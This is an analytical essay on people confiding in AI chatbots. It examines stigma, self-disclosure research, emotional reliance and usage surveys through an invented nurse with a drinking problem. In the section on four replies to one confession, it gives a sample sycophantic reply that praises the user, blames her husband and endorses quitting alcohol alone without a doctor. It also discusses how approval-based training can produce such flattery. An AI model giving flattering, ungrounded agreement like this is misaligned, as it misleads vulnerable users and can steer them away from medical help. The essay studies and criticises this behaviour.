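# Non-judgemental AI confidants: stigma, self-disclosure, sycophancy and emotional reliance

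## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Most of their makers sell them as general assistants for searching, writing and schoolwork, while a smaller group of products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offers companionship. People confide in both kinds. They describe a symptom, a debt or a failing marriage and ask for comfort or advice, and some say they chose a chatbot because it would not judge them. Whether this does them good is disputed. It can get people to talk about problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But companies may have reasons to build chatbots that agree with their customers, and customers may come to rely on chatbots in place of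 friends, family or a doctor.

Ruth, an invented user, is a 41-year-old nurse who has drunk a bottle of wine most nights for two years. At one in the morning she tells a chatbot something she has told nobody else, that on Tuesday she drove her daughter to school with alcohol from the night before still in her system. She writes that she is ashamed of this, that she drinks because her husband criticises everything she does, and that she will stop on her own this weekend, without a doctor. Her message contains an act, a feeling, an explanation and a plan, and a listener can respond differently to each.

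Stigma may explain why Ruth has told nobody. Public stigma consists of a society's hostile beliefs about a group, such as that heavy drinkers are weak or that a nurse who drinks is a danger to her patients, and the treatment that follows from those beliefs. Self-stigma sets in when Ruth applies the beliefs to herself and concludes that she is weak. Anticipated stigma is her expectation that other people would judge, reject or devalue her if they found out. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, describe this last form as especially relevant to whether people speak and seek help. It doesn't require actual hostility, so even if Ruth's husband would take the news kindly, she will keep quiet as long as she expects him not to. Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure fear of negative evaluation, a more general worry about being thought badly of on any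 subject. Someone can score low on these and still dread the discovery of one particular secret.

Ruth is engaging in self-disclosure at one in the morning, which means she is voluntarily telling a listener something personal. Psychologists built their theories of disclosure around human listeners, but Chen and colleagues extend the term to AI systems. They also warn against reading too much into these disclosures. Ruth has avoided a risky conversation, but she hasn't changed the attitudes of her husband or her manager, or attitudes at her hospital. Chen and colleagues call this stigma buffering, meaning protection from exposure to judgement without any change in the attitudes that produce it.

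### Four replies to one confession

A condemning reply to Ruth might be "You put your daughter and everyone else on that road at risk. A nurse ought to know better." An accepting reply might be "I'm glad you told me. How much do you drink on a usual night, and have you tried to stop before?" A validating reply might be "After two years of hiding this, of course you feel ashamed and frightened." A flattering reply might be "You're a devoted mother carrying more than most people could. Your husband is the real problem here, and you're strong enough to do this on your own."

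The accepting reply shows non-judgement, which means only that the listener does not condemn the speaker. The same listener could still say that Tuesday's drive was dangerous. Validation also tells Ruth that her feelings are understandable, but it takes no position on her husband or the weekend. Agreement treats her explanation or her plan as right. Agreement is not wrong in itself, and Ruth may well be right about her husband, but the flattering reply agrees without grounds. The chatbot has heard only one side of the marriage, and stopping suddenly after long heavy drinking can cause seizures, which is a good reason to involve a doctor. This is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

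So a warm tone is not enough to show that a reply is sycophantic, and often the whole reply is not enough either, because one has to know something about the facts. Researchers therefore use proxies, which differ. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier work: agreeing with factual errors, endorsing the user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting political views the user already holds, and failing to question how the user has framed a problem. The paper's own experiments use active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, which can include deserved affirmation. The paper also uses "validation" in another sense, classing it with recognition of a person's strengths as esteem support and reserving "emotional support" for understanding and care. The validating reply to Ruth is closer to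 emotional support in this sense. These differences matter when comparing results, since a finding about affirmation in general may not apply to unwarranted affirmation.

Any of the replies except the condemning one might leave Ruth feeling understood, meaning she believes, rightly or wrongly, that the listener grasps and cares about what she said. Condemnation can come from language models as well as people. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which models produced negative judgements of people with mental illness, including people with substance use disorders.

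Which reply Ruth gets depends largely on how the developer trained the model. In the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A model at that stage could continue Ruth's message in any of the four ways, since people have written all four. The developer then adjusts it further, towards replies that people or other models rate highly, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. The result therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what they look for, and a clinician may rate the flattering reply differently from a user at one in the morning. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies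 to prompts about mental health or rated the safety of the model's answers.

### When reliance becomes unhealthy

Emotional reliance means regularly turning to an AI system for comfort, reassurance or guidance about feelings. One confession is ordinary use, but if Ruth comes back most nights to calm herself down, she is relying on the system emotionally. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance similarly in *From Reliance to Overreliance* and do not consider it a problem in itself. Reliance is unhealthy when it worsens a person's relationships, judgement, functioning or access to needed help.

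That definition requires evidence of damage, which is harder to find than evidence of heavy use. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which is relying on an AI compulsively, exclusively, or in a way that reduces one's autonomy, from relational harm, which is harm a person suffers within the relationship or through it. They applied this scheme to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Behaviours relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, so at least five in six of the conversations with those behaviours showed no observable harm. However, transcripts don't capture all harm, and volunteers from two companion apps don't represent other people well.

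Other researchers also do not infer dependency from how much people use AI or how affectionately they talk to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real-world use of language models can disempower people. Under its coding rules, very long conversations and affectionate language do not count as dependency, nor does a preference for AI when other resources remain available and functional. Even extended emotional processing with an AI does not count if the user keeps other support and copes with daily life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a different and rather demanding standard for emotional dependence, involving craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

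An observer would therefore learn little from the number of nights Ruth used the chatbot, and would want to see that she had stopped ringing her sister, cancelled the doctor, begun to miss shifts, or become unable to make a decision without asking the chatbot first. The observer would also need some reason to blame the chatbot, because drinking alone can cause all of these. That means comparing what Ruth did with what she would have done without the chatbot. The same comparison is needed to tell whether there has been displacement, where a conversation with AI replaces one that would have happened with a person. If Ruth would otherwise have told nobody, her confession to the chatbot did not displace a conversation.

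The best-known figure on the subject does not meet this standard. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this estimate to support the claim that some users have developed, or risk developing, pathological dependence. OpenAI's account of concerning use mentions harm to relationships, well-being or obligations, but the published figure is for potential attachment, and *Who's in Charge?* measures attachment without dysfunction on a separate scale from dependency. The share of users whose reliance is unhealthy could be smaller than 0.15%, or larger if the harm appears mostly outside their conversations with ChatGPT.

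### How many people confide in AI

Ordinary use is easier to count, but estimates from 2025 and 2026 surveys range from a tenth of respondents to nearly two thirds, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. Twelve per cent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and 54% for schoolwork. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives figures for US adults in February 2026 of 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share using chatbots for emotional support or advice is about twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

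Two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21 allow a rough comparison over time. In February and March 2025, McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 young people for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025) and found that 13.1% had asked generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous. In November 2025, much the same team asked 1,009 people a slightly different question for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), and the figure was 19.2%. The growth seems to be in occasional use. The share of users who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so they made up between 8% and 9% of all young people surveyed both times. In the later survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they used AI this way.

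The highest figures come from Europe. Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026) surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 for the French data-protection regulator CNIL and the health insurance group Vyv. It found that 48% of respondents in France, 54% in Sweden, 62% in Ireland and 63% in Germany used AI for intimate and personal matters. This broad category appears to include anyone who reported at least one of four uses, one of which was advice on handling conflicts. For the use closest to the American question, advice when sad, angry or mentally unwell, the French figure drops to 32%.

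Ipsos bva also asked 475 of the French users for their reasons. Just over half chose AI's constant availability, 36% wanted to feel heard without judgement, and 35% wanted to talk about things they tell nobody else. The last two reasons were more common among respondents whose questionnaire scores suggested an anxiety disorder (41% and 43%) than among the rest (32% and 31%).

In Britain, a survey of 2,028 people by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and that 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts companionship and social interaction as emotional purposes, along with support. Enock and Margetts give a similar figure of 31% in *Large Language Models in the UK*, but theirs is a share of regular users of language models, not of all adults.

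Reliance requires regular use, and the surveys differ most on how common that is. Roughly 3% of young Americans in the November 2025 survey asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least weekly. In France, a third of young AI users talk to AI about their personal life or ask it for advice at least weekly, which is more than a quarter of all young people there. I doubt that national habits explain a gap that size. The French question does not mention distress, so the answers probably included a good deal of everyday advice.

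### The argument in five links

The case against the AI confidant, in its fullest form, goes like this:

1. Stigma raises the cost of telling other people.
2. A machine lowers that cost, because users expect no judgement from it, and so they take to it what they hide from others.
3. Users prefer replies that agree with them.
4. That preference shapes products, because companies train models on users' approval and earn money from their return.
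5. Repeated use of such products becomes unhealthy reliance.

Each of these is a separate empirical claim, and any of them can be true while others are false. Ruth may dread her husband's reaction but find a chatbot no easier to talk to, because she wonders who will read the log. She may confide in it but find its flattery irritating. Users may enjoy flattery while companies train against it because they fear lawsuits or bad press. And millions of people may regularly use a flattering product without harm to their marriages or work.

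Every link in the argument must also apply to the same people. The first two links concern people who expect stigma, but a preference for agreement might be found in a sample of users in general, which would not show whether people like Ruth share it or feel it more strongly. The conclusion could be true even if the middle of the argument were false. Relief from judgement alone might bring Ruth back every night. She could then give up on the doctor even if the chatbot were scrupulously honest, so removing the sycophancy would not help her.

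## What stigma research predicts about a listener that cannot judge

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called people in Ruth's position "discreditable". Her drinking doesn't show, so her colleagues think well of her, but they might stop if they found out. Unlike someone with a visible scar, who has to handle other people's reactions to it, Ruth has to handle information. She must decide whom to tell, how much and when, and what to say about the empty bottles. People get skilled at this. *I Didn't Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out to Anyone*, a study of adolescents with early psychosis, describes Jacob, who had learned that some people cope with the news and others withdraw. He made sure that anyone he expected to withdraw saw him functioning well before he told them.

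Bruce Link, another sociologist, explained in 1987 where the expectation of rejection comes from. People grow up learning what their society thinks of mental patients. This does them no harm until they are diagnosed themselves and expect others to think the same of them. Link measured this expectation by asking whether people agreed with statements about what "most people" believe, such as that entering a psychiatric hospital is a sign of personal failure. Stronger agreement went with greater demoralisation and more unemployment, but only among people who had a psychiatric label. David Vogel and Stephen Wester (2003) applied similar reasoning to counselling. They found that students' discomfort with disclosing, and the risks they expected from it, predicted their attitudes to counselling at least as well as their reasons for going did.

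Hiding a stigma does harm too. Pachankis, in *The psychological implications of concealing a stigma* (2007), disputes the common assumption that people with a hidden stigma escape the troubles of people with a visible one. Ruth can't tell whether a remark about how tired she looks is sympathy or suspicion, and somebody could find her out any day. *What Predicts Visibility Management at Work?* cites a study in which students who were gay, bulimic or from poor families, all things they could hide, reported lower self-esteem than both students with visible stigmas and students with none. Hiding may not bring acceptance either. In the four studies of *Hidden Costs of Hiding Stigma*, people with concealable stigmas said they preferred to hide them in company, yet hiding lowered their sense of belonging, because they felt inauthentic and talked less about themselves in general.

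Someone like Ruth therefore has strong reasons both to keep quiet and to speak. A listener that is unlikely to judge her should appeal to her more than to someone with nothing to hide.

### What telling someone does, and how much depends on the reply

In 2010 the psychologists Stephenie Chaudoir and Jeffrey Fisher set out the disclosure processes model, which tries to explain when telling somebody about a hidden stigma benefits the person who tells. The model starts with that person's goals, which can be approach goals (to gain something, such as a closer friendship) or avoidance goals (to prevent something, such as a quarrel). *Why U.S. science and engineering undergraduates who struggle with mental health*, which applies the model to university teachers with depression or anxiety, gives the example of a teacher who speaks up to explain poor work in advance. Chaudoir and Fisher expected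 people with approach goals to benefit more, partly because people focused on avoiding rejection watch for signs of it. Ruth has both kinds of goal, since she wants comfort and picked a chatbot to avoid a scene.

The next stage is the disclosure itself, which includes what Ruth says, how much she reveals, with how much feeling, and how the listener reacts. In the model, disclosure can then lead to later effects by three routes. The first is relief from inhibition, since Ruth no longer has to work at keeping the secret. The second is social support, if the listener comforts her or takes over the school run. The third is a change in what other people know. Once her husband knows, he may stop pouring her a glass, and she can stop inventing reasons not to drive. The effects can reach Ruth, her marriage and eventually the people around them. They also feed back into later disclosures, because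 a good reception makes the next one easier and a bad reception makes it harder. Chaudoir, Fisher and Simoni (2011) used the same sequence, including the feedback loop, to review research on how people with HIV decide whom to tell.

Much of the benefit in this model depends on how the listener responds. Expressing the secret may be enough to relieve inhibition, but support requires a good reply, and practical support requires someone who can help physically, such as by driving Ruth somewhere. Disclosure changes what other people know only if the listener is part of Ruth's life, so a private talk with a chatbot cannot have that effect.

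*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* makes a similar distinction between benefits that depend on a response and benefits that don't. Putting a feeling into words can dampen it whoever is listening, an effect psychologists call affect labelling. Beals (2009) describes a survey of 306 health workers and students in which those who concealed more distressing information were more depressed and anxious, even after the researchers controlled for social support. This suggests that concealment does harm beyond the loss of support. But in Beals's own two-week diary study, the benefit of disclosure came from feeling supported.

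*Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, a thesis on hidden stigma, found that disclosure and concealment are distinct, and that concealment better predicts depression and life satisfaction. Ruth could tell a chatbot everything and still hide her drinking from everyone she knows. She would be disclosing more without concealing less, and on this evidence concealment matters more to her health.

### Person, machine or silence

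Ruth first has to decide whether to speak and to whom. *Promoting a culture of sharing the error*, a study of how resident doctors talk about their mistakes, uses the simpler disclosure decision model, in which people weigh what they expect to gain from telling against the risk. Some invented numbers illustrate how that decision changes when one of the possible listeners is a machine.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a person she tells would respond well, which she values at 10, and a 40% chance that the person would judge her, which would harm her by an amount c. Telling a person is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4c. She thinks an AI has a 50% chance of giving a useful reply, which she values at only 6 because the AI can't hug her or sit with her in a waiting room. She also sees a 2% chance of judgement, through a harsh answer or a leak. Telling the AI is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.02c,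 and telling no one is worth 0.

The two listeners are equally beneficial when 6 − 0.4c = 3 − 0.02c, or c ≈ 7.9. Telling a person is still better than silence until c reaches 15, where 6 − 0.4c falls to zero.

| Cost of being judged (c) | Telling a person | Telling the AI | Choice without AI | Choice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | Person | Person |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Person | AI |
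| 20 | −2.0 | 2.6 | Silence | AI |

Below 7.9, the AI makes no difference. Between 7.9 and 15, it replaces a conversation with a person that would have been worth having. Above 15, the user talks to the AI instead of staying silent. Users at 10 and 20 would both tell a researcher that they prefer the AI because it won't judge them, so the researcher couldn't tell from their answers that only the user at 10 has given up a human conversation.

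The user at 10 thinks she has gained from the AI, because she swapped something worth 2 for something worth 2.8. An extra option can't hurt a person who values all her options correctly, but c is an expectation, and people who anticipate stigma can get it wrong. Suppose the correct value of c for her husband is 5. Telling him would have been worth 4 and the AI is worth 2.9, so the AI has left her 1.1 worse off. Now suppose the user at 20 has an equally kind husband. She has overestimated c by more, but without the AI she would have told nobody, so it leaves her 2.9 better off, even though her preference for it rests on the same kind of error.

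A similar reversal happens if users leave later benefits out of the sum. At a c of 10, the AI leads by only 0.8. If telling her husband would also have led Ruth to see a doctor, and she didn't think of that, using the AI is a loss whenever seeing the doctor is worth more than 0.8. The user with a c of 20 would not have told her husband anyway, so she does not miss a doctor's appointment by using the AI.

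Human conversation is still not the right choice for everybody, because some people who expect harsh judgement are correct. A nurse whose manager would report her, for example, has a high c for good reason. *Honest, Open, Proud* is a peer-led programme that helps people with mental illness decide whether and how to tell others, without pushing them to do so. *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact* describes non-disclosure in a stigmatising environment as a perfectly reasonable choice.

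The result also depends heavily on the 2%. If Ruth believed that her hospital might get the log, telling the AI would carry a risk much like that of telling a person. If she puts that chance at 20% or more and the other numbers stay the same, the AI is not her best option at any value of c. She tells a person if c is below 15 and otherwise tells nobody.

Several testable predictions follow. The AI's advantage over a person is 0.38c − 3, which grows with c, so a preference for machines should be weak or absent on dull topics and stronger on shameful ones. It should also be stronger among people who expect stigma than among those who don't, and it should shrink or vanish among people who distrust whoever runs the machine. Lastly, talking to the AI should not automatically reduce fear of human judgement, because c affects the choice of listener but is not changed by it. Ruth can talk to the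 AI every night and still expect the same reaction from her husband. Experiments that compare human and machine listeners bear mainly on the prediction about topics. Surveys and interviews with people who already use AI, or have had the chance to, bear on the prediction about people.

### Who actually turns to AI

Users do give non-judgement as a reason for confiding in chatbots. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, through two weeks of diaries, chat transcripts and an interview each. Seventeen mentioned feeling safer from judgement or from unwanted sharing of what they said. One participant explained that an AI "can't form opinions about you". But all 24 mentioned convenience and useful, personalised information. The study also left out anyone taking mental health medication, who might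 have had more stigma to fear than most.

One of the surveys recorded a choice, which is stronger evidence than a stated reason. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* (2024), Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues surveyed American adults online in 2021, then offered them a session with Tabatha, a scripted chatbot that screened for depression and suggested resources. Participants were paid whether or not they accepted. Of the 329 people in the analysis, 222 agreed. Among the 83 who said they were currently distressed, only label avoidance predicted agreement. Label avoidance means staying away from services to avoid being labelled mentally ill, and the researchers measured it with a questionnaire on the self-stigma of seeking help. Each extra point on the questionnaire went with about 14% higher odds of accepting.

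That is what the theory predicts, but it rests on very few people. Seventy-three of the 83 accepted, so the result depends on how ten refusers differed from the rest, and the lower end of the confidence interval (1.01) is barely above no effect. In the full sample, the predictors were symptoms and how useful people expected the chatbot to be, though the paper's discussion contradicts its results by naming perceived stigma in place of usefulness. People already in treatment were more likely to accept Tabatha (about 82%) than those who were not (61%). Kosyluk and colleagues hope that such a chatbot could lead people who avoid clinics towards care, but the follow-up produced little data. Two weeks later, 56 users received a text message, nine opened the link in it, and five reported having used the resources.

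Hannah, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *As Effective as You Perceive It*, found almost no relationship between stigma and how much people used ChatGPT, though they had expected heavier users to report more stigma. Among 73 people, mostly Australian psychology students, who had used ChatGPT for their own mental health difficulties, amount of use correlated at 0.07 with anticipated stigma and −0.01 with self-stigma. The researchers had excluded everyone who had never used ChatGPT this way, more than four fifths of the original 397 people. The study could therefore test whether stigma goes with heavier use among users, but not whether it leads people to start using ChatGPT this way.

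Hannah and colleagues also compared people who found ChatGPT equally helpful. Among them, heavier users expected more stigma, with a coefficient of 0.31, which fits the idea that stigma drives people to chatbots. But heavier users also tended to find ChatGPT more helpful, and people who found it helpful expected less stigma. This indirect path contributes −0.24, which brings the total to the original 0.07, and it fits the idea that a helpful chatbot eases the fear of judgement. Edith Cowan University publicised this second result in its press release on the study, *AI chatbots could help reduce mental health stigma*, which says that people who felt ChatGPT was effective were more likely to report reduced anticipated stigma. But the researchers measured everything once, so they could compare stigma between people but could not show that it fell in anyone. People who expect little judgement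 from others may simply find it easier to benefit from a chatbot.

The most detailed evidence concerns Ash, an emotional support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs two of the paper's four authors. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, surveyed Ash users by email and analysed the 395 who wrote about why they had avoided therapy or what it had been like. Coders marked whether each answer mentioned shame or stigma, trouble getting an appointment, or cost. The 19% who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash's capacity to help them 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than the other respondents did. The gap barely changed when the researchers controlled for how much people wanted to improve their mental health. The effect is modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

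Stamatis and colleagues also matched the answers to usage records. People who had trouble getting therapy appointments used Ash for 64% more sessions than others, and people who had trouble affording therapy used it for 70% more. People who mentioned shame used it for about 20% fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. So stigma was associated with valuing the chatbot but not with returning to it. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, which depends on the users whom stigma attracts coming back often enough to become reliant.

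Shame was linked to higher ratings only among people who had already seen a mental health professional (0.62 points, against 0.03 among those who never had). Stamatis and colleagues suggest that fear of evaluation can persist after someone starts therapy. This is plausible, and some participants did describe dismissive therapists. However, the two groups answered different questions. People who had never seen a professional were asked why, while everyone else was asked for any other thoughts on their experience with professionals. Someone who mentions shame in reply to the open question may feel it more keenly, or may have had a worse time in therapy, than someone who gives it as one reason among several. The difference in wording may therefore explain part of the gap between the groups.

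Nearly three quarters of the sample had talked to a professional at some point, so they would not necessarily have stayed silent without Ash. Those who mentioned shame were especially likely to rate Ash above their past therapy, by a margin of 0.75 points. They may have escaped a bad experience or stopped before reaching a better one, and a satisfaction rating doesn't show which.

Two attitude studies agree with the theory, but neither can show what causes what. In *What Drives Patient Preferences for AI Chatbots Over Doctors?*, Liu, Zou and Yang (2026) fitted a causal chain to survey answers. People who perceived more stigma around health disclosed more to chatbots. Those who disclosed more were more confident in handling their emotions, which predicted more trust in chatbots, but they also worried more about privacy, which predicted less. Trust in turn predicted a preference for chatbots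 over doctors. The researchers took the order of the chain from theory, and a survey can't confirm it, because people who already prefer chatbots would also disclose more to them. *Understanding young adults' attitudes towards using AI chatbots for psychotherapy* suggests that young adults whose self-stigma puts them off human therapy may be more inclined to try AI therapy. It also found that those who attached self-stigma to using AI therapy viewed it less favourably and human therapy more favourably.

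The invented example left out the stigma of using a chatbot for support. Thirteen of the 24 people whom Volpato and colleagues interviewed described stigma or conflict over using AI for emotional support, and one spoke of feeling "stupid speaking to a robot about your feelings". A user who tells a chatbot a secret can end up keeping the conversation secret too. This might help explain why, in McBain and colleagues' later survey, most young people who asked AI for mental health advice had told nobody that they did.

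### When the stigmatised group uses AI less

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that LGBTQ+ respondents were less likely than others to have used a chatbot, the reverse of what we would expect if stigma pushes people towards machines. The survey, run in August and September 2026, asked 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations involving mental health, sexual health or relationships. Averaged over the situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot, with a 95% credible interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more. The gap was clearest for relationships, at 10 points. Transgender respondents, who arguably face the harshest judgement of anyone in the sample, were the least enthusiastic. A third felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents.

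The comparison group had only 13 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The written answers are more informative because they show who in the group turned to AI. One respondent was still in the closet when asking a chatbot how sexual orientation might change after a gender transition. Another lived in a rural, religious area and expected a fairer hearing from a chatbot than from anyone nearby. Respondents who had friends and family they trusted often said they would rather ask those people. This pattern fits the theory better than the group average does, because anticipated stigma concerns the reactions of particular listeners. A gay man with accepting friends may have a lower c than a heterosexual nurse who drinks.

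One respondent also distrusted the machine's owner. Though otherwise positive about AI, he would not mention his gender or sexuality to a chatbot for fear that it was "somehow hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people". He would put the chance of exposure through an AI far above 2%. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who are not yet out may value a private listener most and have the most to lose from a leak.

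The surveys give moderate support to the claim that fear of judgement draws some people to AI, but little to the claim that it determines how much they use it. Nearly all of the results come from measuring people at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether stigma came before chatbot use, whether chatbot use changed the stigma, or whether something else, such as severe symptoms, increased both. Samples of current users also leave out people who tried a chatbot and gave up. Nor can these surveys show what users would have done without the AI. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much judgement people expect before they start, give a random subset of them access, and then compare whom each group confided in.

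### Buffering stigma and reducing it

Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the prediction that fear of human judgement will not fall by itself. They argue that many researchers have measured willingness to talk to an AI and then written as though they had measured stigma. To study stigma, researchers would have to measure things that stigma buffering need not change, such as whether users still feel ashamed, whether employers discriminate, or how much distance people want to keep from someone with a mental illness.

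Some chatbots do reduce stigma. Chen and colleagues cite four studies of systems designed for this, using guided contact, education, or exercises in empathy and perspective-taking. Users blamed people with mental illness less, feared them less, wanted less distance from them and were more willing to help. In some of these systems, the chatbot plays someone who is struggling or discloses a mental illness, and the user, unlike Ruth, listens or gives care. The listener's attitudes are the ones that change, so such a system would help Ruth only if her husband or her manager used it.

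One product could do both jobs, and Chen and colleagues recommend trying the combination. They also allow that buffering may be useful in itself, as an easier way into screening or referral. Researchers have to measure directly whether users then go on to talk to a person, and the five reported uses of Tabatha's resources provide little evidence.

Buffering might also harm other people. Pasek, Filip-Crawford and Cook (2017), in *Identity Concealment and Social Change*, describe a tension between the individual's reasons to conceal and the good that disclosure can do for a stigmatised group. When people come out as gay, or as recovering from addiction, they make the group more visible and more ordinary, which can soften the attitudes that made them hide. But a person deciding whether to speak has little reason to count that benefit. If AI takes over conversations in the middle band, between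 7.9 and 15 in the example, fewer husbands and managers learn that someone they respect has the condition they look down on, and c stays high for the next nurse. Surveys of chatbot users could not detect this effect, because it would build up slowly and partly among people who never used a chatbot.

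## Whether people tell a machine more than a person

Someone can prefer a chatbot because it won't judge them and still tell it no more than they would tell a nurse. To measure what people disclose, researchers ask them the same questions in different ways, preferably assigning the method at random, and compare the answers. A clinic that asked Ruth how much she drinks might get one number in an interview, another on paper and a third on a computer. Researchers have made such comparisons since the late 1960s, when the computer did little more than display a form.

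### Computer forms

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. All compared a computer with an interview or a paper form, and most covered private or unflattering topics, such as psychiatric symptoms, drug use or a criminal record. On average, people disclosed more on the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). This means the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 63% of the people in the comparison group did. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and without the six most extreme the figure fell to 0.21.

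The average combines a computer advantage of 0.62 over face-to-face interviews with one of only 0.20 over paper forms. A paper form has no interviewer either, so most of the gain over interviews probably came from removing the interviewer, not from adding the computer. This inference is rough because the two figures come mostly from different experiments.

The computer's advantage was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for other questions (0.16), as expected from the worked example in the last section. It was also larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had expected a larger effect among people whose lives depend heavily on other people's decisions, though they note that patients may also be poorer or less used to computers.

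The computer's advantage shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to its lowest level in those from 1992 to 1994. Later studies asked fewer sensitive questions, but the decline also appeared when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. They suggest that early users may have been in awe of computers or not grasped the risks of telling them things, but the evidence for that is poor. The effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults did, and they cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more than other people. They also suggest that later software looked more like a printed test, which may have reminded people that somebody would assess their answers.

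*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared computer and paper surveys from 1991 to 2010. Across 48 samples and more than 125,000 people, respondents admitted to sensitive behaviours about 1.19 times as often on a computer as on paper. At that ratio, if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It was 1.07 for having been a victim of abuse or having attempted suicide, which could be chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues (1999) found little difference between computer and paper, but Gnambs and Kaspar point out that it covered personality and social desirability scales, not things people had done.

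Gnambs and Kaspar ranked behaviours by sensitivity, measured as how often people skipped the question relative to how often they said yes. Driving under the influence, which is Ruth's secret, ranked as more sensitive than drinking. In the American samples, the computer's advantage grew with sensitivity, from a predicted ratio of 1.43 for the milder behaviours to 1.63 for the most sensitive. Being alone made a larger difference, with a predicted ratio of 1.61 for people who answered by themselves and 1.18 for people with other respondents nearby. The advantage fell during the 1990s to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005, possibly because surveys had moved to the web.

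Gnambs and Kaspar cite a few studies that checked whether people's answers were true, using university records or biological tests. In those studies, people admitted more on a computer and their answers were more accurate. Gnambs and Kaspar also cite evidence that anonymity can make people less careful about accuracy. They left out every survey that could identify its respondents, because earlier research suggested that computers draw more admissions than paper only when people are anonymous. Someone logged in to a chatbot under her own name isn't anonymous, even if she believes she is.

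A more basic difference is that a form, unlike a confidant, never replies. Ruth could tick "more than ten units" without anyone being shocked or asking why. Research on forms therefore shows what happens when the listener is removed, not what happens when a chatbot replaces a person as the listener.

### An interviewer on a screen

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested a machine that did reply. The interviewer, SimSensei, was an animated woman on a screen who asked people about their lives and symptoms, nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". A program chose her responses for some participants, and a hidden operator chose them for others. Separately and at random, the researchers told participants either that she was automated or that she was controlled by someone in another room who could see and hear them. This design separates the effect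 of who is listening from that of who the speaker thinks is listening.

Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation during the interview than those who thought a person was in control, scoring 16.54 against 18.61 on a questionnaire. They also showed less impression management, the habit of describing oneself too favourably. Whether a person was actually in control made no detectable difference to either measure.

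The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its other figures imply about half that. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points in each group, so the gap of 2.07 points is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The test statistic gives a similar result, 2√(4.90/130) ≈ 0.39, and the same formula reproduces two of the paper's other effect sizes, both for how usable people found the system. Eleven people did not complete the fear questionnaire, according to the footnotes, but the missing responses do not explain the 0.75.

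Gratch and colleagues also excluded many participants from the analysis. They recruited 239 people and kept 154, mainly because many of the others gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had been in control. Nine software failures and the eleven incomplete questionnaires reduced the sample for the fear result to 134. Excluding people after random assignment could bias the comparison, because those who see through a cover story may differ from those who accept it, and the two experimental groups heard different stories.

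The experiment's human comparison was also unusual, because participants in that group had to imagine a stranger watching them on a monitor and speaking through a cartoon. "I don't even know these people," one complained. Being overheard by a stranger may be more uncomfortable than talking to one, so part of the 2.07 points may reflect discomfort with being watched rather than with human company.

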